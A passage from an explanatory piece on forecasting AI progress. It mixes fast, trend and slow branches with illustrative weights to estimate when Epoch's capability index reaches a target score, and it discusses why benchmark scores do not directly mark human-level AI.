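Forecasters can allow for these possibilities by mixing several trends. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, draws three lines for METR's time-horizon measure: a doubling every seven months, a doubling every three and a half months, and a return from the faster rate to the slower one by the end of 2026. The post also mentions insiders whose forecasts for human-level AI had two peaks, because progress depends heavily on how long companies keep buying more chips.

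Suppose someone wants to know when the best score on Epoch's index will reach 196, up from 166 in September 2026. By Epoch's rule of thumb, that 30-point rise would mean time horizons 64 times as long. The weights and speeds below are invented to show the method.

| Branch | Weight | Points per year | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research feedback doubles the rate | 20% | 30 | 1 year |
| The trend since 2024 continues | 50% | 15 | 2 years |
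| Shortages or decisions slow progress | 30% | 5 | 6 years |

Suppose also that the wait within each branch has a typical error of about 25% (a standard deviation of 0.25 on a natural logarithmic scale). The chance of reaching the score by time t is then

0.2 × F_fast(t) + 0.5 × F_trend(t) + 0.3 × F_slow(t),

where each F is the chance of reaching it by then if that branch is the right one.

| Forecast | Median | 80% range |
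|---|---|---|
| Trend only | September 2028 | February 2028 to June 2029 |
| Mixture with weights of 20%, 50% and 30% | November 2028 | September 2027 to May 2033 |
| Mixture with weights of 15%, 35% and 50% | February 2030 | October 2027 to February 2034 |

With the first set of weights, the median moves by less than two months, but the 80% range becomes more than four times as wide, mostly on the late side. Reporting only the median would therefore hide nearly everything the branches add.

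The last row shows another problem with medians. The median falls between September 2029 and September 2030, but there is only about a 4% chance that the score will be reached in that year, because it lies in the gap between the trend branch and the slow branch. A planner would do better to prepare for both an early date and a late date than for the median.

The weights should change as evidence comes in. After one year the best score would be about 171 on the slow branch, 181 on the trend and 196 on the fast branch. These scores are far enough apart that one year of results would rule out at least one branch for most purposes, unless progress switched branches partway. That could happen because the branches aren't independent. A sudden acceleration could frighten governments into slowing AI down, and a shortage of chips could lead companies to look for more efficient methods.

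### From a benchmark score to human-level AI

None of these dates is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch set the scale of its index using two AI models, and no score on it means "can do any job a person can". A forecaster has to assume which score would mean that, just as Moravec had to assume that human-level AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power.

The score assumed to represent human level can affect a forecast as much as the trend does. The trend since 2024 would reach 180 points in August 2027 and 220 points in early 2030. At five points a year, the two scores would be reached eight years apart. More data on the slope would not help to choose between them.

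Even a perfect score on the index might not be enough, because a model could achieve one and still be unable to learn a job over several months or notice that its instructions were mistaken. In 2025, Second Thoughts criticized people for reading METR's chart as confirmation that AI would replace most remote workers within five years, when the chart covers only certain kinds of software task.

Checking how test scores relate to real work is more useful here than extending the trend line. For example, OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks show how often models with known test scores finish work that somebody needed. If such figures existed for many occupations, a forecaster could estimate what score each kind of work requires and how much that score varies. The forecast would then be a range of dates for different jobs, and some jobs might have no date.
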